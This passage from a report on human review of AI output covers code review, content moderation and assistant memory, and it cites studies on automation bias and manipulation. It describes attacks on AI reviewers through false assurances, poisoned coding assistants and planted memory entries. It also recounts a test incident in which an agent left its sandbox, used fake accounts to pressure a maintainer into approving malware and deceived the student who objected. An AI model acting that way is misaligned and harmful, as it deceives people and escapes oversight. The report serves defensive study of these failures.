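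As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Organisations should confirm which date now applies to their type of system.

Requiring reviewers to be aware of automation bias is a low standard. The physicians in Qazi's trial had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, but bad advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training helped, but it clearly wasn't enough. Gaube and colleagues propose a more demanding test, in which oversight counts as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible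 for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A manager who has read a notice about automation bias but has no time to call an auditor is in that position.

### Choices for a review

| Choice | What supports it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Show the AI's answer first | It is quick, and physicians who judged first did no better overall (Schlicker and colleagues) | People may search less carefully where the AI reports no problem |
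| Have the reviewer judge first | It reduced overreliance in the 2021 experiment, and it leaves a record of unaided judgement | Reviewers may abandon correct answers when the AI disagrees |
| Keep the judgements separate | Dividing sentences by the AI's confidence beat both the AI and people alone (Jain and colleagues) | The same false evidence can mislead both, and a deceived AI may be confident |
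| Show the verdict and reasons | They helped most when the AI was right | They misled people most when it was wrong |
| Add a confidence rating | Ratings from three other models helped physicians | The AI's own rating did not prevent overreliance, and other models may believe the same lie |
| Show only the evidence | It helped when the AI was right and did no clear harm when it was wrong | The evidence may be planted or selective, and practised reviewers may gain nothing |
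| Require an outside source | It can expose a claim that both the AI and the reviewer would believe | It takes time, lacks a direct test, and fails if the interested party controls that source too |

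## Review code that an AI wrote or checked

A software developer who doubts a claim about a piece of code can often check it by reading and running the code, while a purchasing manager who doubts Supplier B's audit has to find an outsider who can confirm it. Whether reviewers check the code this way depends partly on what they read first.

### Who writes what the reviewer reads

Developers who want to change a shared program usually submit a pull request, a proposed change that somebody else has to approve. The reviewer sees the changed lines, a title and description, and any comments from earlier reviewers. In many projects, an AI now also reviews the change.

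In an open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, an outsider can write almost all of this. The contributor writes the code, its comments, the description and usually the tests, and can answer objections in the public discussion. The AI's review also draws on the contributor's words. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues note in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) that the review tools PR-Agent and CodeRabbit give their models the contributor's title and description along with the code.

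Suppose someone submits a change to an online shop's software with the description "Tidies up the login code. No change in behaviour," but the new version removes the limit on how many passwords a visitor can try. The AI reviewer accepts the description, reports that the change has no functional effect and suggests a clearer name for one variable. The human reviewer reads both the description and the report and treats them as independent sources that agree. But the report repeats the contributor's false claim, so the human has met that claim twice, by direct exposure in the description and by transmitted exposure in the report.

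This doesn't require an attacker. A coding agent might remove the limit by mistake and then describe its change in the same words.

### Starting from an AI's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, measured how an AI's review changes a person's. They planted 48 issues in Java and Python versions of six small programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. Some were logic errors, and others were problems such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the program. Then 29 developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, did 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions.

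In one condition, developers had only the code. In another, they also received a review by GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since replaced, and could keep, edit or delete the review's points. In the third, to imitate a future AI that misses nothing important, the researchers wrote a review that listed every planted issue, had ChatGPT reword it, and told developers it was automatically generated.

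| | Code only | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points supplied, average | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied points kept, average | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Points in the final review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time, average | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
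| Confidence from 1 to 5, average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept an average of 89% of GPT-4's points. (The table's 7.1 out of 8.8 is 81%, so 89% is presumably the average of each review's percentage.) They wrote longer final reviews but were no better at finding the planted issues. Two outside developers rated the severity of all the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2 and GPT-4's additional ones 1.6. For example, GPT-4 suggested extra comments for code that was already fairly clear, but missed a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

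Developers who started from an AI's review mostly commented near the lines it mentioned, while those working alone commented on different places from one another. A typical review covered about as many lines in every condition. If two reviewers of a change both start from the same AI review, they will tend to miss the same things, so the team loses some of the benefit of having two reviewers.

The developers still looked for issues themselves, though. Subtracting the points they kept leaves 4.7 points of their own in the GPT-4 condition and 5.6 in the complete one, but they rarely found the planted issues that GPT-4 had missed.

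GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers working alone found about 50%. If their misses had been unrelated, the two together would have found roughly 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.50), but they found only 50%. Either the issues that GPT-4 missed were also hard for people, or its review drew people away from them. The published averages can't separate these explanations, but the researchers' data could if each unaided review were merged with GPT-4's review of the same program, to show what a person and an AI find when neither influences the other.

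The sample is also small. GPT-4's review had an estimated effect of almost exactly zero on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the margin of error includes halving or doubling those odds. GPT-4's reviews were also incomplete rather than deceptive. The experiment is good evidence that an AI's review influences where people comment, but it provides little evidence on whether they would believe a false statement that the code is safe.

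### Earlier comments and AI labels

Comments from human reviewers seem to do less harm. In *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli, 2020), 85 developers each reviewed one code change that contained several bugs. Only some of them saw an existing comment that pointed out one of the bugs. The researchers expected the comment to help people find another bug of the same type but distract them from a bug of a different type.

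The comment made no detectable difference for three of the four bugs tracked. The exception was a bug developers don't normally look for, a missing check for empty values passed to a function. People who had seen a comment about one such bug were much more likely to find the other, and no less likely to find the remaining bug. Spadini and colleagues concluded that comments act as reminders.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Tufano and colleagues. One comment leaves most of the code unmentioned, so the reviewer still has to search the rest, whereas a list of nine points looks like a finished review. The comment was also correct. A comment such as "I checked the login code and it's fine" might have given people a reason to skip that part, but the experiment didn't include one. Spadini and colleagues cite an earlier study of tens of thousands of changes in two open-source projects, which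 found that how often reviewers voted in line with earlier reviewers was related to how prone a change was to defects. That is only a correlation, and other factors were more strongly related.

People might also relax, or become suspicious, when they know that an AI wrote the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not others, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

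Participants looked longer at a passage when it had the label, up to 60% longer for complex code. Their eyes moved in steps of about the same length with or without the label, which the researchers took to mean that they read just as thoroughly. Neither result suggests that the label made people careless. But Khojah and colleagues didn't count how many of the planted faults people found, and told participants that they wouldn't assess their performance. The extra time may have gone into finding bugs or only into wondering about the label.

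The experiment doesn't test anchoring, because "an AI wrote this" gives people no judgement to adjust from. It is more relevant that the label included the instruction that had supposedly produced the code. Of the 32 participants, 14 used this instruction in their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. That is sensible if the instruction is genuine, but when a change comes from a stranger, the stranger wrote the label too.

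### Developers with a compromised assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing whether manipulating an AI also misleads the people who use it. In a poisoning attack, an attacker plants insecure examples in a coding assistant's training data so that it later suggests insecure code. Thirty professional developers completed three programming tasks. Some used a ChatGPT-like assistant poisoned by the researchers, some used a tool that completes code as the developer types, and some worked without help. Those who used the ChatGPT-like assistant were more likely to submit insecure code than either of the other groups.

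The same paper's survey of 238 developers and computer science students suggests a reason. Respondents used such assistants mainly to work faster and avoid repetitive code, and tended to overlook the possibility that somebody had tampered with the assistants. The form of the suggestions may also matter, because a complete block of working code is easier to accept than code suggested a few words at a time.

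These developers never saw the poisoned examples, so this was transmitted exposure, and each insecure suggestion they kept was a joint failure. But they were writing programs, and nobody had asked them to review the assistant's work for defects. The assistant is also outdated, so the rates from that experiment no longer apply. The situation is more common than it was in 2024, though, because agents now write whole features and people read the result. The 2026 experiment with silent defects in an agent's code suggests that the problem persists.

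### AI reviewers and reassuring text

AI reviewers have become much better at finding bugs since the GPT-4 experiment. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 past changes to open-source programs, each of which introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The best agent named the bug among its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for the best model five months earlier.

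Yang and colleagues report that the best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers caught before the change went in and 64.2% of the bugs that people discovered only afterwards. It was therefore about 1.8 times as likely to miss a bug that the original reviewers had missed as one they had caught. This is consistent with some bugs being hard for both people and AI, though the two sets may differ in other ways. Even so, an AI reviewer could have stopped nearly two-thirds of the bugs that people let through.

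Those were ordinary bugs, and nobody was trying to mislead the reviewer. Shahriar and colleagues tested how much the surrounding text can sway a model. They gave eight models the same code and changed only the stated author (a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer, for instance), the wording of the task, or the stated verdict of an earlier check. All eight models were affected. Switching from reassuring to alarming text changed their results by an average of 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author.

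The alarming text made the models more likely to call any code vulnerable, but no better at spotting flaws. They flagged more safe code, and they often changed a verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the real flaw. An organisation therefore can't fix the problem by telling its AI reviewer to distrust everyone.

False assurances seem to be more dangerous than false alarms. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models notes that supposedly came from static analysis software, which examines a program without running it. Some notes were true, some falsely stated that a safety check was present, and others falsely stated that one was missing. Across 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits, false assurances reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy,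 and sometimes improved it.

The likely reason is that a model looks for the check, and finds it, after reading "the check is missing" but doesn't look after reading "the check is present". The sentence "No change in behaviour" would have the same effect as "the check is present" on the AI that reviews the login code.

Several 2026 studies found that attackers can exploit this weakness to get vulnerable code past AI reviewers. Researchers disagree about whether misleading comments in the code still affect the strongest models, and Liu and Gao summarise both sides. The ALIBI study found that false claims of safety in comments misled AI detectors, but Thornton found no significant effect on frontier models in a benchmark of 100 samples. Shahriar and colleagues also describe the newest models as resilient to hostile comments, but found that text outside the code still influenced the models they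 tested.

These results may be compatible. A test with 100 samples can rule out a large effect but could easily miss one of a few percentage points, and a model that has learned to ignore suspicious comments may still be misled by an ordinary description. Yang and colleagues found cases among the mistakes of mid-2026 agents where the agents had relied on misleading descriptions or comments, but they don't say how often this happened. It therefore seems safest to assume that false reassurance still sometimes misleads current models.

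No published study appears to have given people and AI reviewers the same misleading descriptions and counted how often both accepted them. The results of existing experiments can't be combined to estimate this, because the experiments used different kinds of text. Tufano's developers received lists of problems, Spadini's saw a correct comment about a bug, and Khojah's saw a neutral label. None of them read a false assurance, the kind of text that misled the models most.

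### An agent that argued for its own malware

A case from July 2026 illustrates false assurance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well agents could break into a simulated computer network. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, went beyond the simulation and tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

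Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, had spotted the malware and posted a warning. Reuters (2026) reports that two users replied and argued in detail that he was mistaken. The agent controlled both accounts. Demir took them for people and said the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he then ran the code in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, which confirmed that he was right.

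Demir's doubts resemble those of the physicians who abandoned correct answers when an AI kept contradicting them. Unlike them, he could settle the disagreement by running the code. Another AI also helped him, even though it came from the same company as the one he was arguing with.

The agent tried to mislead other AI systems as well as people. It left hidden instructions for AI coding assistants in a second project by the same developer, so a maintainer who asked an assistant for a second opinion might have received advice that the agent had influenced. When Demir challenged the malicious change, the agent altered it to look harmless, so reviewers have good reason to check exactly which version they are approving.

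This was one attempt, so it doesn't show how often people catch such attacks, and the person who raised the alarm had found the project by chance while trying to improve his CV. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards against hacking. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that newer models began the same attack far less often when Anthropic replayed the situation.

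### A procedure for reviewing code

**Reading the code before the description can help a reviewer notice when the description is false.** The reviewer of the login change could read the changed lines, write down what they do, and then open the description. The reviewer's note, "Removes the limit on password attempts", would contradict the description's "No change in behaviour", and the reviewer would notice. A reviewer who reads the description first may see the missing limit as part of the tidying, as the AI did.

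The evidence for this step is indirect, since none of the experiments varied when people read the description. Tufano and colleagues recommend looking at an AI's review only after a manual inspection, but didn't test that order. ALIBI found that separating code from comments the model couldn't verify worked better than telling the model to distrust those comments. Liu and Gao found that instructions didn't reliably help. Having the model check each claim against the code in a separate step raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points when the assurances were false. A second model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

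Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's may suit code review better than medical diagnosis. A diagnosis is a single answer, which the AI can contradict, but a code review is a list of problems, and the AI can add to it without removing anything. But the reviewer needs to know what a change is for. If the project's own members wrote a request for the change, the reviewer can start from that instead of from the contributor's account.

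**Search outside the flagged lines.** This step has the most direct support, because the developers in Tufano's study focused on the lines the AI had mentioned and rarely found the planted issues it had missed. Tufano and colleagues also describe an experiment with 106 people in which reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first, so it may help to vary the order. In the login example, the AI commented only on a variable name, so the reviewer should spend more time on the rest of the change.

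Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers were less effective on large and mixed changes, and on bugs that can only be seen by understanding other parts of the program. The AI reviewers' performance also dropped by as much as 25.5% on a company's private code, which more often required such understanding. These results suggest that a person who knows the project can add the most in these areas. If a change has two reviewers, one could work without seeing the AI's review. This should preserve some of the variety that Tufano and colleagues saw among unaided developers. Nobody has tested whether telling reviewers to look where AI is weaker helps them find more bugs.

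**Reviewers should run tests that the author did not write.** A contributor who removed the limit on password attempts is unlikely to include a test for it, so the code could pass every test without the limit. The reviewer could enter 20 wrong passwords and see whether the shop still allows a twenty-first attempt. Code from a stranger should run in an isolated environment, as it did when Demir checked the malware.

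Running the code also adds a check that AI reviewers often skip. The best agent in Yang and colleagues' benchmark executed code in only 9.7% of its steps. Carefully reading the code author's tests is a weaker substitute. In an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, developers who read the tests before the main code found more defects in the tests but no more in the main code.

The silent-defect experiment showed that generic checks are not enough. A useful test would fail if the contributor's description of the change were false. A reviewer can ask an AI to write the test, preferably a different AI from the one that wrote the code, and give it the project's requirements without the contributor's description. Otherwise the test may repeat the same misunderstanding and pass. Even if a change passes a good test, it can still do harm under conditions that nobody thought to test.

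## Moderate content without absorbing it

A code reviewer can run a program to check whether its description is true. Content moderators, who decide which posts an online platform removes, labels or leaves up, can seldom test a claim so directly, and they read false and manipulative material for whole shifts. Studying them is therefore a natural way to test whether direct exposure to such material misleads reviewers.

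A model has often sorted the posts before a moderator sees them. Platforms have used machine-learning classifiers since around 2016, according to Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, and in January 2025 Meta announced that language models would give a second opinion on some content. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes models handling easy cases automatically and writing out reasons to help people decide the hard ones. A moderator may then read the same false claim twice, in the post and in the model's explanation. The moderator's decision can also become a training example for the next model, so a mistake may affect far more than one post.

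### One reading makes a claim more believable

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to find a claim more believable if you have encountered it before. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Content moderators might be immune, since evaluating posts is their job. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested this with 199 employees of TaskUs, a company that moderates content for large technology firms.

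The moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, took part during their shifts. They rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false, and filled in questionnaires. They then rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones on a six-point scale. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones.

Lin and colleagues report a 7.1% relative increase in belief. The absolute difference is 3.2 percentage points for true and false headlines combined, because repetition affected both about equally. Repetition raised the average rating by 0.10 points, while true headlines scored 0.66 points higher than false ones. A single reading therefore had only a small effect on the moderators' judgement. But a working moderator may see the same claim dozens of times, and earlier research found that the effect grows with further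 exposures. On the other hand, someone deciding whether to remove a post may read it more critically than someone rating how interesting a headline is.

Press accounts are more alarming. In 2019 Casey Newton reported in The Verge that moderators had begun to embrace conspiracy theories from the posts they reviewed. Some former moderators said they had come to doubt aspects of the Holocaust, or no longer believed that 9/11 was a terrorist attack. These reports come from people who noticed a change in themselves or their colleagues. They include no rate or comparison with similar people in other jobs, so they can't show how often the work has this effect. A three-point rise in the share of headlines rated true doesn't show that moderators adopt conspiracy theories either.

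### Ask whether each claim is true

Lin and colleagues then tried a remedy called an accuracy prompt. Some people again rated how interesting the first 16 headlines were, while others rated how accurate they were. Everyone later rated the accuracy of the full set. They ran the experiment first with the general public in India (997 people) and the Philippines (1,184), then with 239 TaskUs moderators who had not taken part before. The table shows how much repetition changed the ratings of false headlines on the six-point scale.

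| Group | After rating interest | After rating accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Public, India | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| Public, Philippines | +0.12 | −0.05 |
| Moderators | +0.09 | About −0.06 (by subtraction) |

In all three groups, the accuracy question cancelled the effect of repetition on false headlines. The result for moderators is the least precise. The question lowered the effect by 0.15 points, but the plausible range is 0.02 to 0.28, so the true reduction could be slight. Another 50 moderators dropped out, and the researchers don't know which version of the task those people received.

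Four of the eight authors worked at TaskUs and one at Google. TaskUs, which recruited the moderators, is a moderation company and has an interest in finding a cheap remedy. But the researchers registered their plans in advance and published their data, and their finding that TaskUs's own staff are susceptible is unflattering to the company. Their practical advice is less well supported than their experimental results, because they suggest asking moderators about accuracy occasionally, whereas participants in the experiment answered the question for every headline in the first set.

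A much larger body of research supports the basic finding. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations on average, and by 0.17 for news headlines. The effect was 0.47 when people had only read or heard the statements the first time, 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task, and 0.10 when they had judged whether the statements were true. General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference.

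That doesn't prove that warnings are useless. Ye and colleagues compared studies that happened to include a warning with studies that did not, and excluded interventions designed to reduce the effect. They also cite an experiment in which a warning helped when people received it before their first reading.

Still, a question could plausibly work better than a warning. Moderators who are warned that some posts are false don't learn which ones, so they can agree with the warning and read on as before. A question about a particular post makes them compare it with what they know. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* suggests that people then store a mental tag of "true" or "false" with the statement, which they may recall when they see the claim again.

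If this is right, the remedy has two limits. The question helps only moderators who know enough, or look up enough, to answer it correctly, because one who judges a false claim to be true stores the wrong tag. The protection also seems to fade after about two days, according to Ye and colleagues, while a popular falsehood can circulate for months. A platform could address both limits by having someone check a claim once against an outside source, then showing the result and the evidence whenever the claim comes back. In the meta-analysis, explicit signals that a statement was false reversed the effect, making repeated statements seem less true than new ones. Feedback and information about unreliable sources appeared to work better than bare labels, though few studies tested each type.

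Moderators also often judge something other than truth, such as whether a post counts as harassment. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* notes that repetition had a larger effect in an experiment where people first rated how funny headlines were than in one where they rated their willingness to share them. People may give some thought to truth when deciding whether to share a headline, but moderators may give it very little when deciding whether a post breaks a harassment rule. If so, making that decision would do little to protect them from the effect of repetition.

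### When the AI's verdict is wrong

A moderator who sees a model's verdict is also open to transmitted exposure. In an early experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans, some of whom also saw fact checks by ChatGPT 3.5, a long-obsolete model. The chatbot labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false, but it also labeled four of the 20 true ones false and was unsure about another 13.

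Seeing the chatbot's fact checks lowered belief in the four mislabelled true headlines by about 13 percentage points. It raised belief in the two false headlines the chatbot was unsure about by about 9 points, so even a hesitant answer can make a false claim more believable. Overall, people became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Fact checks written by people improved this ability by 18 points, but those were always correct and also described the publisher's reputation, so the comparison doesn't show that readers prefer a human source. The experiment couldn't measure the mistake a manipulator would most like to cause, because the chatbot never called a false headline true.

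A more recent experiment is closer to moderation, though its participants were ordinary users, not moderators. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated feed and choose the law that each post broke. One group got a single AI suggestion with a short reason, another got AI arguments for and against several laws, and a third got no help. For each person with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about another.

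When the AI was wrong, 46% of people with the single suggestion chose the correct law, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides, even though the arguments for the wrong law were stronger. When the AI was right, the two groups did about equally well (87% and 82%). The arguments added roughly half a minute to a decision that took more than three minutes. Suggestions that were nearly right misled people most, while irrelevant ones were easier to reject.

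Jain and colleagues found that two opposing arguments made people no more accurate than having no help. This appears to conflict with Sekwenz and colleagues' figures, but those compare two kinds of help rather than help with no help. Arguments on both sides may protect people mainly by leaving them to their own judgement, which would fit both results.

A confident AI verdict can make people check less, even when they give the verdict too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had 1,501 people judge statements based on Wikipedia, each shown with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. When the AI was confident, people would have been right more often if they had followed it. They were too sure of their own judgment, and 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Yet they also spent about 40% less time on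 statements the AI was certain were true than on those it put at 50%. In moderation, reviewers might likewise only glance at a false post that an AI has confidently marked "no violation".

A missing label can mislead too. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels for AI-generated images, people used the presence or absence of a label to judge whether a post's claim was true. They were more susceptible to misleading posts with unlabelled, human-made pictures. These pictures were correctly left unlabelled because people had made them, but the missing label wasn't evidence of whether the claim was true.

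Less is known about how professional moderators respond to wrong verdicts. ForkLog reports that Bloomberg interviewed 13 of them in 2025, and 12 said AI had made their work harder. One said the AI's prompts were wrong 80% of the time and that the team didn't look at them. Moderators like these are unlikely to defer to the AI, but they might start to if it became right 95% of the time. Testing professional moderators with verdicts that are usually right and occasionally wrong would be more informative than further tests on the public.

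### Posts that people catch and models miss

Some harmful posts are obvious to a person but not to a model, for example when the meaning depends on a picture or a local joke. Researchers at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid harmful content, found that human moderators recognised prohibited material better than models that process text and images, but cost about 40 times as much (The Register, *Humans make better content cops than AI, but cost 40x more*, 2025). A human check helps a lot with such posts, provided they reach a human.

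A manipulated case may not reach a human reviewer, because many systems send people only the cases in which the model seems unsure. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a more elaborate version for moderation, in which a second model learns to predict from the first one's output when a person should take over. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the simpler approach on questions about knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was about as confident when wrong as when right, so passing its least confident answers to people raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

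People could also add less than their overall accuracy suggests. They answered about half of all questions correctly, but they were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9%. The AI got about 31% wrong, so people were right on fewer than three in ten of the questions it missed. Those questions were evidently harder than average for people too. Moderation may be similar. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) asked 1,854 American adults and six reasoning models which of two posts was more likely to break a platform's rules, and found that difficulty affected people and models in similar ways. This doesn't prove that they make the same mistakes.

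Better models will leave less for people to correct on ordinary content. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, the best division of work between people and AI would be negligibly more accurate on their task than the AI alone. But nobody wrote the statements in that task to deceive a model. A manipulator who finds a post that a model reliably accepts can send it thousands of times.

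### Wrong labels come back as verdicts

Human labels are valuable because models learn from them. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025), a model trained on examples people selected and labelled scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms, while two widely used moderation models scored 0.77 and 0.74. But training on human labels can also teach a model its moderators' mistakes, much as a chatbot can learn from mistaken ratings. Lin and colleagues raise this concern about the illusory truth effect but did not measure it.

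An example with invented numbers shows how the loop could work. Suppose moderators review 1,000 posts that all break the rules, of which 900 are ordinary violations and 100 repeat a persuasive false claim about a vaccine. Without AI help, the moderators wrongly keep 10% of the ordinary violations and 60% of the vaccine posts.

The platform trains a model on these decisions. Suppose the model learns the majority answer for each kind of post, so it recommends removing the ordinary violations and keeping the vaccine posts. Moderators then review another 1,000 posts of the same kinds, seeing the model's recommendation for each. A correct recommendation halves their error rate to 5%, and a wrong one raises it to 80%.

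| Posts wrongly kept | Without a verdict | With the model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violations (900) | 90 | 45 |
| Vaccine posts (100) | 60 | 80 |
| Total (1,000) | 150 | 125 |

The total number of errors falls, so the platform may conclude that the model is a success, even though the manipulation has become more effective. If the platform trains its next model on the new decisions, 80% of the labels on the vaccine posts will be wrong instead of 60%. The moderators' growing agreement with the model will also look like evidence that both are right.

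The loop can also correct moderators' mistakes. If the moderators had wrongly kept only 40 of the first 100 vaccine posts, the model would have learned to remove such posts, and its verdicts would have corrected the minority who were fooled. In this example, a small rise in belief from repeated exposure matters most when opinion is nearly evenly split, because it can turn a correct majority into a wrong one. Real models also learn from related posts, so the change would usually be less abrupt.

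If the platform recorded whether moderators saw the model's verdict before deciding, it could train only on independent decisions. That would stop the rise from 60% to 80%, but the majority would still be wrong. To correct the label, somebody has to check the vaccine claim against a source outside the platform. Since the model recommends keeping these posts, the check has to include some that it confidently approved. Most approved posts on a real platform are harmless, so a small random sample could easily miss the claim. Sampling the claims that appear in the most posts would be more efficient, and moderators have also read those claims most often.

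## Check what an AI has stored in its memory

A false note in an AI assistant's memory can mislead the assistant for months. A person who reviews the memory and deletes the note prevents every later mistake it would have caused. But the reviewer often sees only a short sentence, with little to show where it came from.

### From an article to a stored preference

Suppose that in March the purchasing manager asks the assistant to summarise an article about refrigerated transport. Supplier B paid for the article, which contains the sentence "Many food companies would probably choose Supplier B for chilled goods." The assistant writes the summary and stores the note "User prefers Supplier B for chilled goods." In June the manager asks for a comparison of four firms. The assistant retrieves the note without reopening the article and ranks Supplier B first.

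Someone who reviews the memory in April can't see the article or the small print identifying it as an advertisement. The memory lacks provenance, the record of where a claim, instruction or memory came from. The word "probably" is also gone, and a claim about other companies has become a fact about the manager. By June the manager may see only a recommendation that the note influenced.

Users rarely ask for these notes. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from donated ChatGPT histories and found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 4.6%, for 7,051 memory updates. In the first study, a model compared the entries with each user's history and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, though some of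 that 9% may have come from uploaded files the model couldn't access. One person typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana".

Condensing a remark can also remove the doubt in it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave casual remarks to two memory tools, mem0 and LangMem. One example was a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion. Both tools always rewrote such remarks as flat statements that Alice had administrator access, while a system that kept the original words never did. Kwon notes that a developer auditing the memory couldn't tell that such an entry was hearsay.

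An AI's memory can also lose track of where a claim came from. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of conversations containing the same claim. In one the user stated it, and in the other it came from elsewhere, such as an outside suggestion that the user never adopted. Of 49 combinations of model and memory-writing instructions, 48 sometimes stored the outside claim as if it had more authority than its source. On average, the systems kept the outside claim in 26% of cases, and about two-thirds of those entries overstated its authority. After the sources were removed from the notes, models acted on outside claims about as often as on the user's own (50.3% and 49.4%). A human reviewer reading the same notes couldn't see where the claims came from either.

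### Thirteen harmful entries, all removed

*VerificAgent* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on human review. The researchers built a system at Microsoft for agents that operate Word, Excel and PowerPoint. An agent collects tips while practising, people check the tips, and the developers then freeze the memory before deploying the agent. To test the system against an attack, the researchers gave the agent 60 harmful instructions to remember. Two automated stages, which condense the agent's experience and discard suspicious phrases, stopped 47. Human reviewers removed the other 13, but with so few entries, their true miss rate could still be roughly 20%.

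The reviewers also had advantages that others may lack. Nguyen and colleagues describe them as domain experts, and the review process included AI suggestions. They don't say how many reviewers there were or whether the reviewers knew that someone had planted harmful entries. In a separate test, software that highlighted doubtful phrases cut the time experienced annotators needed from about 72 seconds per entry to 8.4 seconds. A reviewer can notice an alarming rule in 8.4 seconds, but can't trace a claim back to its source.

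One of the 13 rules was never to ask permission before deleting old file versions, and another was to run background services with maximum privileges. The full set of 60 included rules to send financial data without encryption and to share administrator passwords. Such alarming rules stand out among tips about fonts and slides, and a reviewer can reject them without knowing who wrote them.

The test may also have missed some successful attacks. It counted an instruction as stored only if the memory contained it with at most two small edits. If the agent had paraphrased a harmful rule, as memory systems normally do, the test would have counted the attack as blocked.

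The reviewers also corrected honest mistakes, such as a keyboard shortcut for bullet points that doesn't work. These entries looked plausible, but a reviewer could test the shortcut in PowerPoint. One agent's success rate on PowerPoint tasks rose from 47% to about 53% after the corrections, or two more tasks out of 36. But Nguyen and colleagues treated the reviewed memory as free of errors by definition, so the study can't show how many plausible mistakes the reviewers missed.

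### A preference that anyone might have

The entry "User prefers Supplier B for chilled goods" is harder to judge. It would read the same whether the manager said so in a meeting or the assistant took the idea from an advertisement. Many managers do prefer one supplier, so the entry doesn't look suspicious. A reviewer can't test it by trying it out, because its truth depends on a past event that the entry doesn't record.

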